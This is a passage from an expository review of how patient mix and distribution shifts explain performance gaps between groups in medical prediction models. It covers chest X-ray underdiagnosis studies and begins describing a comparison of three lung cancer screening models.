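Statisticians who evaluate medical tests have studied both the pooled and the stratified measure. Janes and Pepe (2007), in *Adjusting for Covariates in Studies of Diagnostic, Screening, or Prognostic Markers*, noted that adjustment was standard in research on treatments and on the causes of disease, but had received little attention in research on test accuracy. Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009), in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, give an example in which a blood marker is equally accurate in two study centres, but healthy people in one centre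 have higher values. If that centre also has a much larger share of sick patients (83% against 36%), pooling the data makes the marker look too accurate, because a high value partly indicates which centre a person attended. If half of the patients are sick in each centre, pooling makes the marker look less accurate than it is.

Their adjusted measure compares each sick person only with healthy people who have the same value of *V*. Whether this is the best comparison depends on how doctors will use the model. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, prefer comparisons within hospitals when doctors use a model to choose among their own hospital's patients. Their model predicted deaths after brain injury among 2,081 patients in 35 European centres. Its overall concordance, a measure closely related to the AUROC,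 was 0.80, but the average within centres ranged from 0.75 to 0.84 depending on how they weighted the centres. In lung screening, one threshold usually applies to nodules of every size, which is a reason to keep comparisons between people whose nodules differ in size.

Comparing the AUROCs of two groups also leaves out pairs with one patient from each group. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) includes these pairs in its formula for the overall AUROC. A model could rank patients well within each group and still give many sick people in one group lower scores than healthy people in the other.

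### Four ways in which groups can differ

The nodule example assumes that patients with nodules of the same size are alike in every way that matters. Groups can also differ in how much risk the same features carry, or in how a disease presents. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out how each kind of difference affects a model's performance. They use *X* for the patient's features and, as above, *Y* for the outcome, *A* for the group and *R* for the score. In their main analysis, they assume that the data are accurate and represent the patients the model will be used on, which rules out selection bias. They also assume that accurate predictions for every group serve the goal of fairness.

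Features such as age and smoking come before a disease and may help to cause it. When a model relies on them, Pfohl and colleagues distinguish two basic differences between groups:

- Covariate shift means that the groups have different features, but patients with the same features have the same risk. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024), one example is a model that predicts heart disease and strokes over ten years from age and diabetes. A diabetes clinic sees many more people with diabetes than a general practice does, but two patients of the same age who both have diabetes may have the same risk in either place.
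- Outcome shift means that the groups have the same features, but the same features go with different risks. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, consider a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. If a hospital schedules extra check-ups for heart failure patients who also have kidney failure, their risk will differ from what the same diagnoses would otherwise imply.

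Symptoms, blood tests and scans mostly show the effects of a disease that is already present. When a model relies on them, the groups can differ in two other ways:

- Label shift means that the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. Van Amsterdam gives the example of detecting strokes on brain scans. A specialist stroke centre sees more strokes than an ordinary hospital, but a stroke may look the same on the scan in either place.
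- Presentation shift means that the disease is equally common in both groups but looks different. A hormone called B type natriuretic peptide helps doctors diagnose heart failure, but Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, note that kidney failure can also raise it. If kidney failure is more common in one group, more people in that group will have high values without having heart failure.

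Real groups often differ in several of these ways at once, which Pfohl and colleagues call a complex shift. NLST participants without a high school diploma were older and had larger nodules, and they may also have had more unrecorded exposure to workplace dust.

### Why the best possible model has unequal error rates

In this analysis, the most accurate model possible with a given set of features gives each patient a score equal to the true risk among people who share those features. Even this model can have very different error rates in two groups.

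Suppose that 2% of patients with small nodules and 10% of patients with large ones have cancer, in both groups, and that nodule size is the only available information. The best model assigns scores of 2% and 10%. At a threshold of 6%, it flags everyone with a large nodule. If each group has 1,000 patients, including 200 with large nodules in group A and 500 in group B, the results are as follows:

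| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with cancer | 36 | 60 |
| Cancers flagged | 20 (56%) | 50 (83%) |
| People without cancer | 964 | 940 |
| False alarms | 180 (19%) | 450 (48%) |

Group B has far more false alarms, and group A has far more missed cancers. Both gaps arise because the groups have different numbers of patients on each side of the threshold, a problem statisticians call infra-marginality. The same thing happens with Hedden's coins. A developer could narrow the gaps only by using different thresholds, adding new information or making some predictions worse.

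None of the shifts that Pfohl and colleagues consider guarantees that the best model will perform equally well in both groups on every measure. Under label shift, the features of sick people are distributed the same way in both groups, as are those of healthy people. A model that ignores group membership will therefore have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in each group. Other measures can still differ, as positive predictive value did in the colour blindness example.

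Even this exception disappears if the model uses group membership. When a disease is more common in one group, the best prediction for a member of that group is higher than for someone outside it with the same symptoms. More people in the group then exceed the threshold, including people who don't have the disease.

### Which comparison removes the gap

Pfohl and colleagues say that a factor *V* explains a performance gap if, among patients with the same *V*, neither the score nor the outcome depends on the group. In symbols, {*R*, *Y*} ⊥ *A* | *V*, where ⊥ means "is independent of". They ask whether this condition holds when *V* is the full set of features *X*, the outcome *Y* or the score *R*:

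| Difference between groups | Model that ignores group membership | Best possible model that uses group membership |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | *X*; also *R* if the model is the best possible | *X* or *R* |
| Label shift | *Y* | *R* |
| Outcome, presentation or complex shift | None of the three in general | *R* |

Under covariate shift, comparing patients with the same features removes the gap because they have the same risk and get the same score. Under label shift, comparing patients with the same outcome is enough to remove it, because their features have the same distribution in both groups.

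Under outcome shift, patients with the same features have different risks depending on their group, and the sick patients in each group tend to have different features. So conditioning on the features *X* doesn't remove the gap, and neither does conditioning on the outcome *Y*. The same is true of presentation shift, in which, depending on the group, the same symptoms indicate different risks and the same disease produces different symptoms.

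Comparing patients with the same score tests calibration. If the scores are well calibrated in each group, any remaining performance gap comes from how the scores are distributed in each group. The best model that uses group membership is always calibrated in each group. However, Pfohl and colleagues warn that a poorly fitted model can also pass this test, as well as one that compares patients with the same features.

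Medical researchers rarely condition on everything a model uses. A model that reads a whole CT scan can use more information than age and nodule size, so a gap could persist after conditioning on those two factors even under covariate shift, as in the emphysema example. A persistent gap could also have a different cause, such as an unrecorded exposure that raises the risk in one group.

### A weighted test

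To check for a gap that *V* does not explain, Pfohl and colleagues compare a group's actual performance with the performance of the whole population after giving it the group's patient mix. They call the difference *Tₐ*:

*Tₐ* = *E*[*m*(*R*, *Y*) | *A* = *a*] − *Mₐ*

The first term is the average of a performance measure *m* in group *a*. The second, *Mₐ*, is an average of the same measure over all patients, each weighted in proportion to *P*(*A* = *a* | *V*), the probability that a patient with that value of *V* belongs to the group. If *V* explains the gap, *Tₐ* should be zero, apart from chance variation.

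In the example with a 15.5-point gap, the false positive rate for large nodules is 40% in group A and 50% in group B. Suppose each group has 1,000 cancer-free patients. The pooled false positive rate is then 5% for small nodules and 47.1% for large ones, since 500 of the 700 large nodules belong to group B. With group B's equal mix of sizes, the population would have a rate of 26.1%. Group B's actual rate is 27.5%, so its *Tₐ* is about 1.4 points, and group A's is about −1.4 points. These values are smaller than the 3.5 points from the midpoint method partly because each group is compared with a population that includes its own members. If both groups had the 40% rate for large nodules, *Tₐ* would be zero for both.

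This example weights only cancer-free patients, as the mix formula requires. Pfohl and colleagues calculate their weights for *X* from all patients, and the two approaches can give different results. Suppose that half of the patients in each of two groups have large nodules, and that a model flags all the large nodules and none of the small ones. Nobody with a small nodule has cancer. Among patients with large nodules, 10% have cancer in group A and 50% in group B, because many people in group B worked with asbestos, which the model has no information about.

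Out of every 100 patients, group A has 95 without cancer, 45 of whom get a false alarm (47%). Group B has 75 without cancer, 25 of whom get one (33%). Within each nodule size, the false positive rate is the same in both groups, at either 0% or 100%, so conditional separation holds. Reweighting the cancer-free patients by nodule size removes the gap. Reweighting all the patients by nodule size leaves the gap at 14 points, because both groups already have the same mix of sizes.

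Pfohl and colleagues test a stricter condition than conditional separation, one that also requires patients with the same *V* to have the same risk of disease. In the asbestos example, their test would reveal that the model lacks an important risk factor, but a test of conditional separation would not. Researchers who report that a gap disappeared therefore need to state which patients they reweighted.

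### Results from simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues first tested their analysis on simulated data, where they knew what caused every difference. They created seven settings: the four basic shifts, a complex shift for each causal direction, and one in which the two groups had almost no features in common. For label shift, for example, the outcome occurred in 50% of one group and 10% of the other. In each setting, they trained models on 50,000 simulated people and tested them on another 20,000. Some models ignored group membership, some used it as a feature, and some were trained separately for each group.

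The results generally matched the theory. For models that ignored group membership, controlling for *X* removed the gap only under covariate shift or when the groups had almost no features in common. Controlling for *Y* removed it only under label shift. The pattern for *X* held for AUROC, sensitivity and specificity. Adding group membership usually improved predictions, except in the two settings where controlling for *X* removed the gap. But it often raised sensitivity and lowered specificity, or the reverse.

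They then used census records from California for two non-clinical prediction tasks. One was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, using features such as age, education and occupation. The other was to predict whether a person aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. The data covered about 950,000 people for the income task and 730,000 for the insurance task, divided into six racial and ethnic groups. The outcomes varied widely between groups. For example, 50% of white people and 20% of Hispanic people earned more than $50,000.

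For income, the features explained much of the difference in performance, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions only slightly. For insurance, the features generally didn't explain the differences, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group. This suggests that people in different groups with the same recorded features had different chances of having public insurance. Nobody knows the true causal structure of these data, so the experiment can't confirm that the method attributed the gaps correctly. It also can't show how often recorded risk factors explain gaps in medicine.

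A performance gap that no single control removes may still have several measurable parts. Feng and colleagues divide the gap into three parts by replacing one group's baseline characteristics, such as age, with the other's, then doing the same for other features, such as diagnoses, and finally for the relationship between features and outcomes. The approach resembles Kitagawa's and a related method that economists use to study differences in income, but it works with complex models. Developers can use the result to choose a repair. If the features account for most of the gap, developers typically retrain the model on reweighted data. If the relationship between features and outcomes differs, the usual advice is to collect more data from the affected group and adjust the model to it.

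### Patient mix in medical statistics

Long before they used machine learning, doctors knew that error rates depend on patient mix. In 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein observed that studies of diagnostic tests often included too narrow a range of patients. Researchers now call the variation in error rates between different mixes of patients the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that a pregnancy test would seem more accurate in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, because few women at the clinic are in the very early stages of pregnancy, when the test is most likely to be wrong.

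Doctors diagnose many diseases by applying an agreed cut-off to a continuous measurement, such as blood sugar or blood pressure. People whose true value is close to the cut-off are the easiest to misclassify, so a group's error rates depend on how many such people it contains. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated two populations in which 20% of people had a disease. In the population with more people near the cut-off, a test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. In the other, where the values of sick and healthy people were further apart, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 99%.

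The differences can matter to individual patients. In one hypothetical example, a general practitioner reads about a test for bacterial infection. The test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study comparing infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic. If 10% of the practice's patients have such an infection, a positive result seems to mean a 78% chance of infection. In a study of the general population, the same test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so a positive result means only a 50% chance of infection.

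The sensitivity and specificity of real tests also vary with patient mix. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, in about a third of which sensitivity or specificity changed with disease prevalence. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied cervical smear tests in 1,781 women and found that age, place of testing and human papillomavirus infection all affected sensitivity or specificity. According to *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, the smallest amount of disease a tuberculosis test can detect is fixed, but its sensitivity depends on how many patients exceed that amount.

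The spectrum effect makes pure label shift unlikely. For sensitivity and specificity to be the same in two groups with the same disease, the groups need similar proportions of mild and severe cases, and similar proportions of people without the disease who have conditions that resemble it. Disease severity is therefore a natural choice for *V* when researchers examine a gap in sensitivity.

Van Amsterdam tested a related prediction that AUROC should vary more between settings for models that predict future disease than for models that diagnose existing disease. In data from 1,170 evaluations of 342 cardiovascular models, the relative change in AUROC had about eight times as much variance for predictive models as for diagnostic ones. The result fits the theory, but only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and van Amsterdam acknowledges that many diagnostic models also use risk factors such as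 age.

Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, describe a way to separate the effect of patient mix from faults in a model when testing it in a new hospital. They repeatedly simulate each new patient's outcome from the model's score to calculate the AUROC that these patients would produce if the scores were exactly right. The difference between this expected AUROC and the original one reflects patient mix, and the difference between the expected and observed AUROCs reflects faults in the model.

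In one simulation, a model's AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 in a new population. The new patients were more alike and thus harder to rank. This difference alone was expected to lower the AUROC to between 0.88 and 0.89, so it explained nearly all of the fall. In another simulation, the AUROC stayed at 0.92 even though the model's weights were wrong for the new population. The new patients varied more, which made them easier to rank and hid the error. With correct weights, the expected AUROC was 0.96. A stable AUROC therefore does not prove that a model works equally well in both populations.

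Nieboer and colleagues also tested a model that predicts death after brain injury. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial used to develop it and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. In one study, the AUROC was 0.68 and the expected value was 0.69, which suggests that patient mix explains the drop from 0.71. In another, the AUROC was 0.69 but the expected value was 0.74, which suggests faults in the model. *Model-Based ROC Curve* later extended the approach to the whole ROC curve, and *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* extended it to small groups of patients.

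The same method could compare two groups of patients in one hospital. One advantage over conditioning on a few risk factors is that it accounts for the whole distribution of scores. But the expected AUROC depends on the model's own scores, so it will be too high for a group whose scores are too extreme. Researchers therefore also need to check calibration in each group.

### When the first premise can be tested

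The first premise of the argument is that the gap disappears among patients with the same *V*. Researchers can test this only if they have recorded *V* in both groups and patients with the same *V* can get different scores. If patients with the same *V* always get the same score, the model passes the test automatically.

The strata also need to be narrow enough. In the example with a 15.5-point gap, the model's false positive rate for large nodules was 40% in group A and 50% in group B. Suppose the "large" stratum combines medium nodules, with a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, and very large ones, with a rate of 60% in both. If two thirds of group A's nodules in this stratum are medium, compared with one third of group B's, the overall rates are 40% and 50%. The 3.5 points of the gap that seemed to come from unequal treatment are then due to patient mix within a stratum that was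 too broad.

Both groups must also have patients in each stratum, a condition that statisticians call overlap or positivity. Comparing false positive rates requires cancer-free patients from both groups at every value of *V* in the comparison, and comparing sensitivity requires patients with cancer from both groups at each of those values.

Poor overlap can make the results very unstable. Suppose only two of group A's 1,000 cancer-free patients have large nodules, and a researcher reweights the group to match group B, where half do. Each of the two patients then represents 250 people, so a single additional false alarm between them raises group A's weighted false-alarm rate by 25 percentage points, and one fewer lowers it by the same amount.

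The weights that Pfohl and colleagues use never become this extreme, because they are probabilities between 0 and 1. With these weights, though, poor overlap can hide a gap. If group A had no patients with large nodules, the population's false positive rate for large nodules would be group B's own rate. If the rates for small nodules were also equal, *Tₐ* would be zero for group B whether its false positive rate for large nodules was 40% or 90%. The same problem arises if *X* is detailed enough to nearly identify a patient's group.

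One solution is to compare only the kinds of patients who are common in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues also tried a method of this type, developed by Cai and colleagues, and got largely similar results in their simulations. Conclusions from such a comparison apply only to the patients in the overlap, so if the oldest patients come almost entirely from one group, it cannot show whether the model treats them fairly.

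Finally, each stratum needs enough patients, which is especially difficult for sensitivity because cancers are rare. The first round of CT screening in NLST had 288 confirmed cancers among more than 26,000 people. Dividing them evenly across two groups and six strata leaves 24 cancers in each cell. If the true sensitivity is about 90%, the difference between two cells has a margin of error of roughly 17 percentage points, so a real gap of 10 points would usually go undetected. Pooling the strata gives a more precise estimate but can hide gaps that run in opposite directions. Reporting a confidence interval for the remaining gap is therefore more informative than saying the gap is no longer statistically significant.

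## The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-ray models

In medical imaging, the first prominent dispute about whether patient mix explains a performance gap concerned chest X-rays. Several hospitals have released large collections of these images for research, labeled with the diseases they show. Most of the labels come from software that searches radiologists' reports for mentions of disease.

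Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained models on three such collections: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford Hospital (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (112,120). They also trained models on all three combined. Each model was a DenseNet, a common type of neural network for images. It received only the image, not the patient's age, sex or race, and produced a score for each disease and one for "no finding", meaning that none of the listed diseases is present.

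The study focused on "no finding" because a hospital might use that score for triage, and sick patients whom the model cleared would then wait longer to see a doctor. Its main measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of sick patients whom the model labels "no finding". This is a false positive rate because "no finding" counts as the positive result. The overdiagnosis rate is the share of healthy patients whom the model does not label "no finding". The study used the same threshold for all groups.

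In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, black patients, Hispanic patients and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher rates. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In the Stanford and combined data, women and younger patients also had the highest rates. In the NIH data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the rate for patients over 80 came from only 37 images, and the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses that its researchers are studying.

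Groups with high underdiagnosis rates generally had low overdiagnosis rates. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that this ruled out simple noise, which would have raised both rates, and concluded that the models selectively underdiagnosed underserved patients. They warned that the models might be amplifying a bias already present in medical records, since doctors underdiagnose some of the same groups. However, a shared threshold produces the same pattern whenever one group's scores are higher overall, whatever the reason.

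### How a dataset can produce a gap

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the experiment could not settle whether the models were fair, because differences in the datasets could produce the same results.

Some of these differences are in patient mix. Among women over 40 in the Stanford data, 7% of white, 9% of Asian and 9% of black patients had "no finding". Among women under 40, the figures were 15%, 14% and 21%. Bernhardt and colleagues would expect a single threshold to produce unequal error rates in groups that differ this much in age and health.

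Under pure label shift, a model that ignores group membership would still have equal underdiagnosis rates across groups, but chest X-rays are unlikely to fit that case. A model can often detect from the image that a patient is young, and may assign a lower probability of disease. Groups also differ in which diseases they have. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the patients their models missed were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion, and less likely to have pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. A group with fewer effusions could therefore have a higher underdiagnosis rate even if the model detected each disease equally well in every group.

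Another possible cause is wrong labels. Suppose 100 patients in a group are sick, but doctors missed the disease in 20, so the records list those 20 as healthy. A model that repeats the doctors' mistakes will match the records and seem to miss nobody, while a model that recognises all 100 will seem to have overdiagnosed 20. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random into training and test data, so any such errors were in both. Bernhardt and colleagues wrote that under these conditions an unfair model may show no gap and a fair one may show a gap.

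The critics also saw a contradiction in the original interpretation. Reading the gap as underdiagnosis requires the test labels to be largely correct. But the training labels come from the same source, so they would be largely correct too and could not have taught the model to underdiagnose. This objection challenges the idea that the models learned the bias from wrong labels. It doesn't rule out other defects, since a model trained on perfect labels can still perform poorly on a group with few training examples.

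*Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022) made a similar criticism, and the original team replied to both. In their 2021 paper, the team had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even if a disease is less common in one group, because members of that group are still at a disadvantage if the model misses their disease more often. This argument is about whether a gap is justified, while the critics were mainly asking what explains it.

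### Rebalancing the test sets

In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), Glocker, Jones, Bernhardt and a colleague then measured how much of the gap came from the make-up of the test data. They trained DenseNets on Stanford and Boston images from white, Asian and black patients, and set each threshold so that the overall false positive rate was 20%.

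The groups differed in ways that could matter. Black patients in the Stanford data were on average five to eight years younger than the others. In the Boston data, 38% of black patients' scans had "no finding", compared with 29% of white patients'.

To correct for this, the researchers used test-set resampling. They left the model unchanged and drew a new test set from the old one at random, with replacement, so that some images appeared several times and others not at all. They chose the images so that the three racial groups were equally large and had similar ages and the same prevalence of disease. The effect is much the same as reweighting the patients. The results for white and black patients were as follows:

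| | White: original | White: rebalanced | Black: original | Black: rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis rate, Stanford | 20% | 20% | 23% | 20% |
| Underdiagnosis rate, Boston | 19% | 20% | 25% | 21% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, Stanford | 77% | 78% | 71% | 72% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, Boston | 84% | 85% | 79% | 80% |

The gap in underdiagnosis disappeared in the Stanford data and shrank from six percentage points to one in the Boston data, but the gap in sensitivity for pleural effusion did not shrink in either dataset.

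Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models really were worse at detecting effusion in black patients. The Stanford results support this. After rebalancing, the AUROC was 0.85 for black patients, 0.87 for white patients and 0.88 for Asian patients. But in the Boston data it was 0.90 for black patients and 0.89 for white patients. The Boston model missed more effusions in black patients but also raised fewer false alarms for them (16% against 22%), which suggests that the problem was the shared threshold rather than the model's ability to recognise the disease.

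Rebalancing had little effect on the underdiagnosis gap between the sexes. In the Boston data, the underdiagnosis rate was 21% for women and 19% for men before and after rebalancing. In the Stanford data, it stayed at 20% for both sexes, but a gap opened in the share of healthy patients the model correctly cleared, which went from 79% for both sexes to 78% for women and 82% for men. The researchers had balanced the racial groups, not the sexes, so these figures don't show what would happen if men and women were matched on age and disease prevalence.

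Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images. The underdiagnosis rate for black patients was 23% in the Stanford data and 25% in the Boston data, whichever hospital's images the model was trained on. They took this to suggest that the gaps came from the test sets. But a bias common to both hospitals would give the same result, and both collections used the same type of labelling program.

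### What a rebalanced test set can reveal

Rebalancing can expose a defect in a model as well as show that a gap is due to patient mix. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) built three disease detectors on a foundation model, a large pretrained network that developers adapt to many tasks. They compared the detectors with a DenseNet on rebalanced Stanford data, measuring performance as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For "no finding", the new detectors scored 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than their average across groups. For pleural effusion, they scored 10.7% to 11.6% lower for black patients. The DenseNet had much smaller gaps on the same patients, so patient mix alone cannot explain the difference between the models.

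A gap that disappears after rebalancing is harder to interpret. Rebalancing copies images together with their labels, so if doctors overlooked more disease in black patients, the new test set contains the same mistakes. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists disagreed about labels at similar rates across groups, and suggests that label noise was therefore not a major cause of the gaps in its own model. But radiologists who all overlook the same disease will agree with each other, so disagreement rates don't capture those errors.

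Rebalancing for age can also hide an unfair use of age. Suppose a model treats signs of youth in an image as evidence of health, and so misses many sick young people of every race. If black patients are younger on average, it will miss a larger share of sick black patients. The racial gap will disappear once the groups have the same ages, even though the model's handling of young patients caused it. Since Glocker and colleagues equalised age and prevalence together, their results don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

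The rebalanced figures also look more precise than they are. For healthy black patients in the Stanford data, the 95% confidence interval for the share the model correctly cleared narrowed from 80–88% to 80–82% after rebalancing. But the test set had only 879 black patients, and resampling their images can't provide more information about black patients in general.

### Models that can detect race

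The dispute became more pressing when Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) reported in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. Differences in body mass index did not explain this result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55, barely better than chance, while the image models still reached 0.92 to 0.99 among patients with similar body mass index. A model that can detect race could use it as a shortcut, meaning a pattern that helps predict the labels in the training data but has no medical basis.

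In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that encode age, race or sex more strongly also have larger gaps. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston data, using several methods and settings. They then froze each model's internal features and trained a new final layer to predict one of these attributes from them. The better this layer performed, the more information about the attribute the features contained.

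Models that encoded age, race or sex more strongly tended to have larger gaps in missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Because the models for each task were tested on the same patients, patient mix alone can't explain why some had larger gaps.

This doesn't prove that the models used age or race improperly. Age affects the risk of many diseases, and even the best possible model that uses such information can have unequal error rates. In line with this, the "no finding" models with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

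Results from other hospitals are better evidence of shortcuts, because a correlation found only in the Boston data should not help a model elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that models with weaker encoding of demographic attributes were often the fairest on new datasets. Training methods designed to remove shortcuts could close the gaps in the Boston data with little loss of AUROC, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to other datasets. For five of the 16 combinations of disease label and attribute, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

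A model can also encode an attribute without using it, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Glocker and colleagues took a network trained only on everyday photographs and found that its features predicted race from Stanford X-rays with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79, almost the same as a disease model's features. General image features can evidently distinguish racial groups, so predicting race from a disease model's features is not enough to show that its diagnoses depend on race.

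*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent link between encoding and performance gaps. The study built classifiers on different layers of one foundation model and tested them on rebalanced Boston data. The classifier that used only early layers encoded race most weakly but had the largest performance gaps. This result conflicts with that of Yang and colleagues less than it seems to, because Gupta and colleagues compared AUROCs, while Yang and colleagues compared error rates at a threshold. A model can have a large gap in one and none in the other.

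### Whether anatomy explains the gaps between the sexes

If a performance gap comes from anatomy, changing the training data may not remove it. Breast tissue absorbs X-rays and can leave the lungs underexposed, so some researchers suspected that this made diagnosis harder in women. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on the Stanford and NIH data in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*. They used one image per patient and trained models on men only, women only, or equal numbers of both.

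For pneumothorax, the models performed better on men in the NIH data, even when trained only on images of women, but better on women in the Stanford data. Breast tissue can hardly explain a gap that reverses between hospitals. The gap also remained when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of each image to remove the breasts. Models trained on either hospital's images had a large gap only when tested on NIH images. Weng and colleagues concluded that the main cause was unknown features of the datasets, which could include patient mix, faulty labels or image quality.

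The direction of the gap may also depend on the model and the choice of diseases. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better overall performance for men in three datasets, including the two that Weng and colleagues used.

### Gaps within a single hospital

The original pattern also appears in newer types of model. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines a model trained on images and text together. In the Boston data, the model's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 percentage points.

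*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far. They built 117 chest X-ray models from nine public image networks, each to detect one of 13 findings such as pneumonia or pleural effusion, and set the thresholds for a sensitivity of 80%. Forty models had a statistically significant racial gap in AUROC across all hospitals combined, but none had one within the Boston hospital or within Stanford. The hospital was a confounder because the racial groups came from the hospitals in different proportions.

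Gaps in false positive rates did not disappear in this way. They were significant in 107 models in Boston, where the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates differed by a median of 12 percentage points, and in 54 models at Stanford, where the median was 6. Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease. Among Boston patients under 40, the models typically raised false alarms for 13% of Hispanic and 28% of white patients without the finding, but detected only 50% of findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in white patients.

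Holding age constant explained much less of the racial gap in Lotfinia and colleagues' study than rebalancing had in Glocker and colleagues' "no finding" results. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age, within the same hospital and with the same X-ray view, the gap in false positive rates was still significant in 88 of the 117 models. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Glocker and colleagues also equalised disease prevalence, did not include Hispanic patients and studied different labels.

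Age explained most of the gaps between patients with different insurance. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the images of people with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older Americans, but only about 30% of the images in the other insurance groups. The insurance gap in false positive rates was significant in 116 models when the researchers compared patients within the same hospital, but in only 18 when they also compared patients within the same age band. The median gap fell from 8.9 to 6.3 percentage points. The gap expected from chance alone rose from 2.0 to 5.4 points because the subgroups were smaller, so the remaining gap was barely larger than chance would produce.

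Counting images instead of patients can also make chance gaps look significant, since one patient may have many X-rays. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients at random, so that any racial gap was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time, compared with 5% for a test that resampled whole patients. Even with the patient-level test, finding no significant AUROC gap does not show that the models rank patients equally well in every group. In Boston, the median gap was 0.060, but a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to count as significant.

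Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers who find a racial gap check the threshold for each group before retraining the model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had warned against separate thresholds for each group because the right threshold is uncertain for small groups, the number of thresholds grows quickly when attributes are combined, and race has no clear boundaries. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, avoided some of these problems by setting separate thresholds for different X-ray views, such as those taken from the front or from the back. This reduced the underdiagnosis gap between racial groups, and a hospital could set thresholds this way without knowing any patient's race.

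## Three lung cancer models put to the test

The chest X-ray researchers mostly disagreed about what explains a performance gap. Gaur and colleagues, who studied lung cancer screening, used the explanation of each gap to decide whether it was fair. They tested three models on the same scans, looked for gaps between groups of participants, and then compared people who shared a clinical risk factor. They published the results for each factor, so readers can check how well the data support their conclusions about fairness.

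### The models and the scans

PanCan2b, a version of the Brock model, is a logistic regression with inputs such as age, sex, family history of lung cancer, emphysema, and the size and type of the nodule. Its developers fitted it to 7,008 nodules from 2,537 people in a Canadian screening study. Venkadesh21 is a deep learning model that processes only a small block of the scan around each nodule, after a person has marked where the nodules are. Sybil, also a deep learning model, processes the whole scan and estimates the risk of lung cancer within one year, two years and so on up to six. Gaur and colleagues used its one-year estimate. Developers trained both deep learning models on NLST scans.

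The test data were 5,911 NLST scans from 3,492 participants, and 581 of them came from people with lung cancer. All the scans came from a collection that Venkadesh21's developers had selected for visible nodules. Gaur and colleagues excluded every scan in Sybil's training set. Venkadesh21 has several versions trained on different parts of the collection, so for each scan they used only predictions from versions that had not been trained on it.

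### From a gap to a verdict

In the first stage, Gaur and colleagues compared seven pairs of groups: women and men, Black and White participants, people with and without a high school diploma, people over 61 and younger people, and people above and below cutoffs for body mass index, height and weight. They calculated each model's AUROC, as well as its sensitivity and specificity at three thresholds. The first detected 90% of all cancers, the second cleared 90% of all cancer-free scans, and the third was the 6% score from the International Lung Screening Trial. A difference in AUROC counted as a gap if it was statistically significant at the 5% level. A difference in sensitivity or specificity counted if the two groups' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

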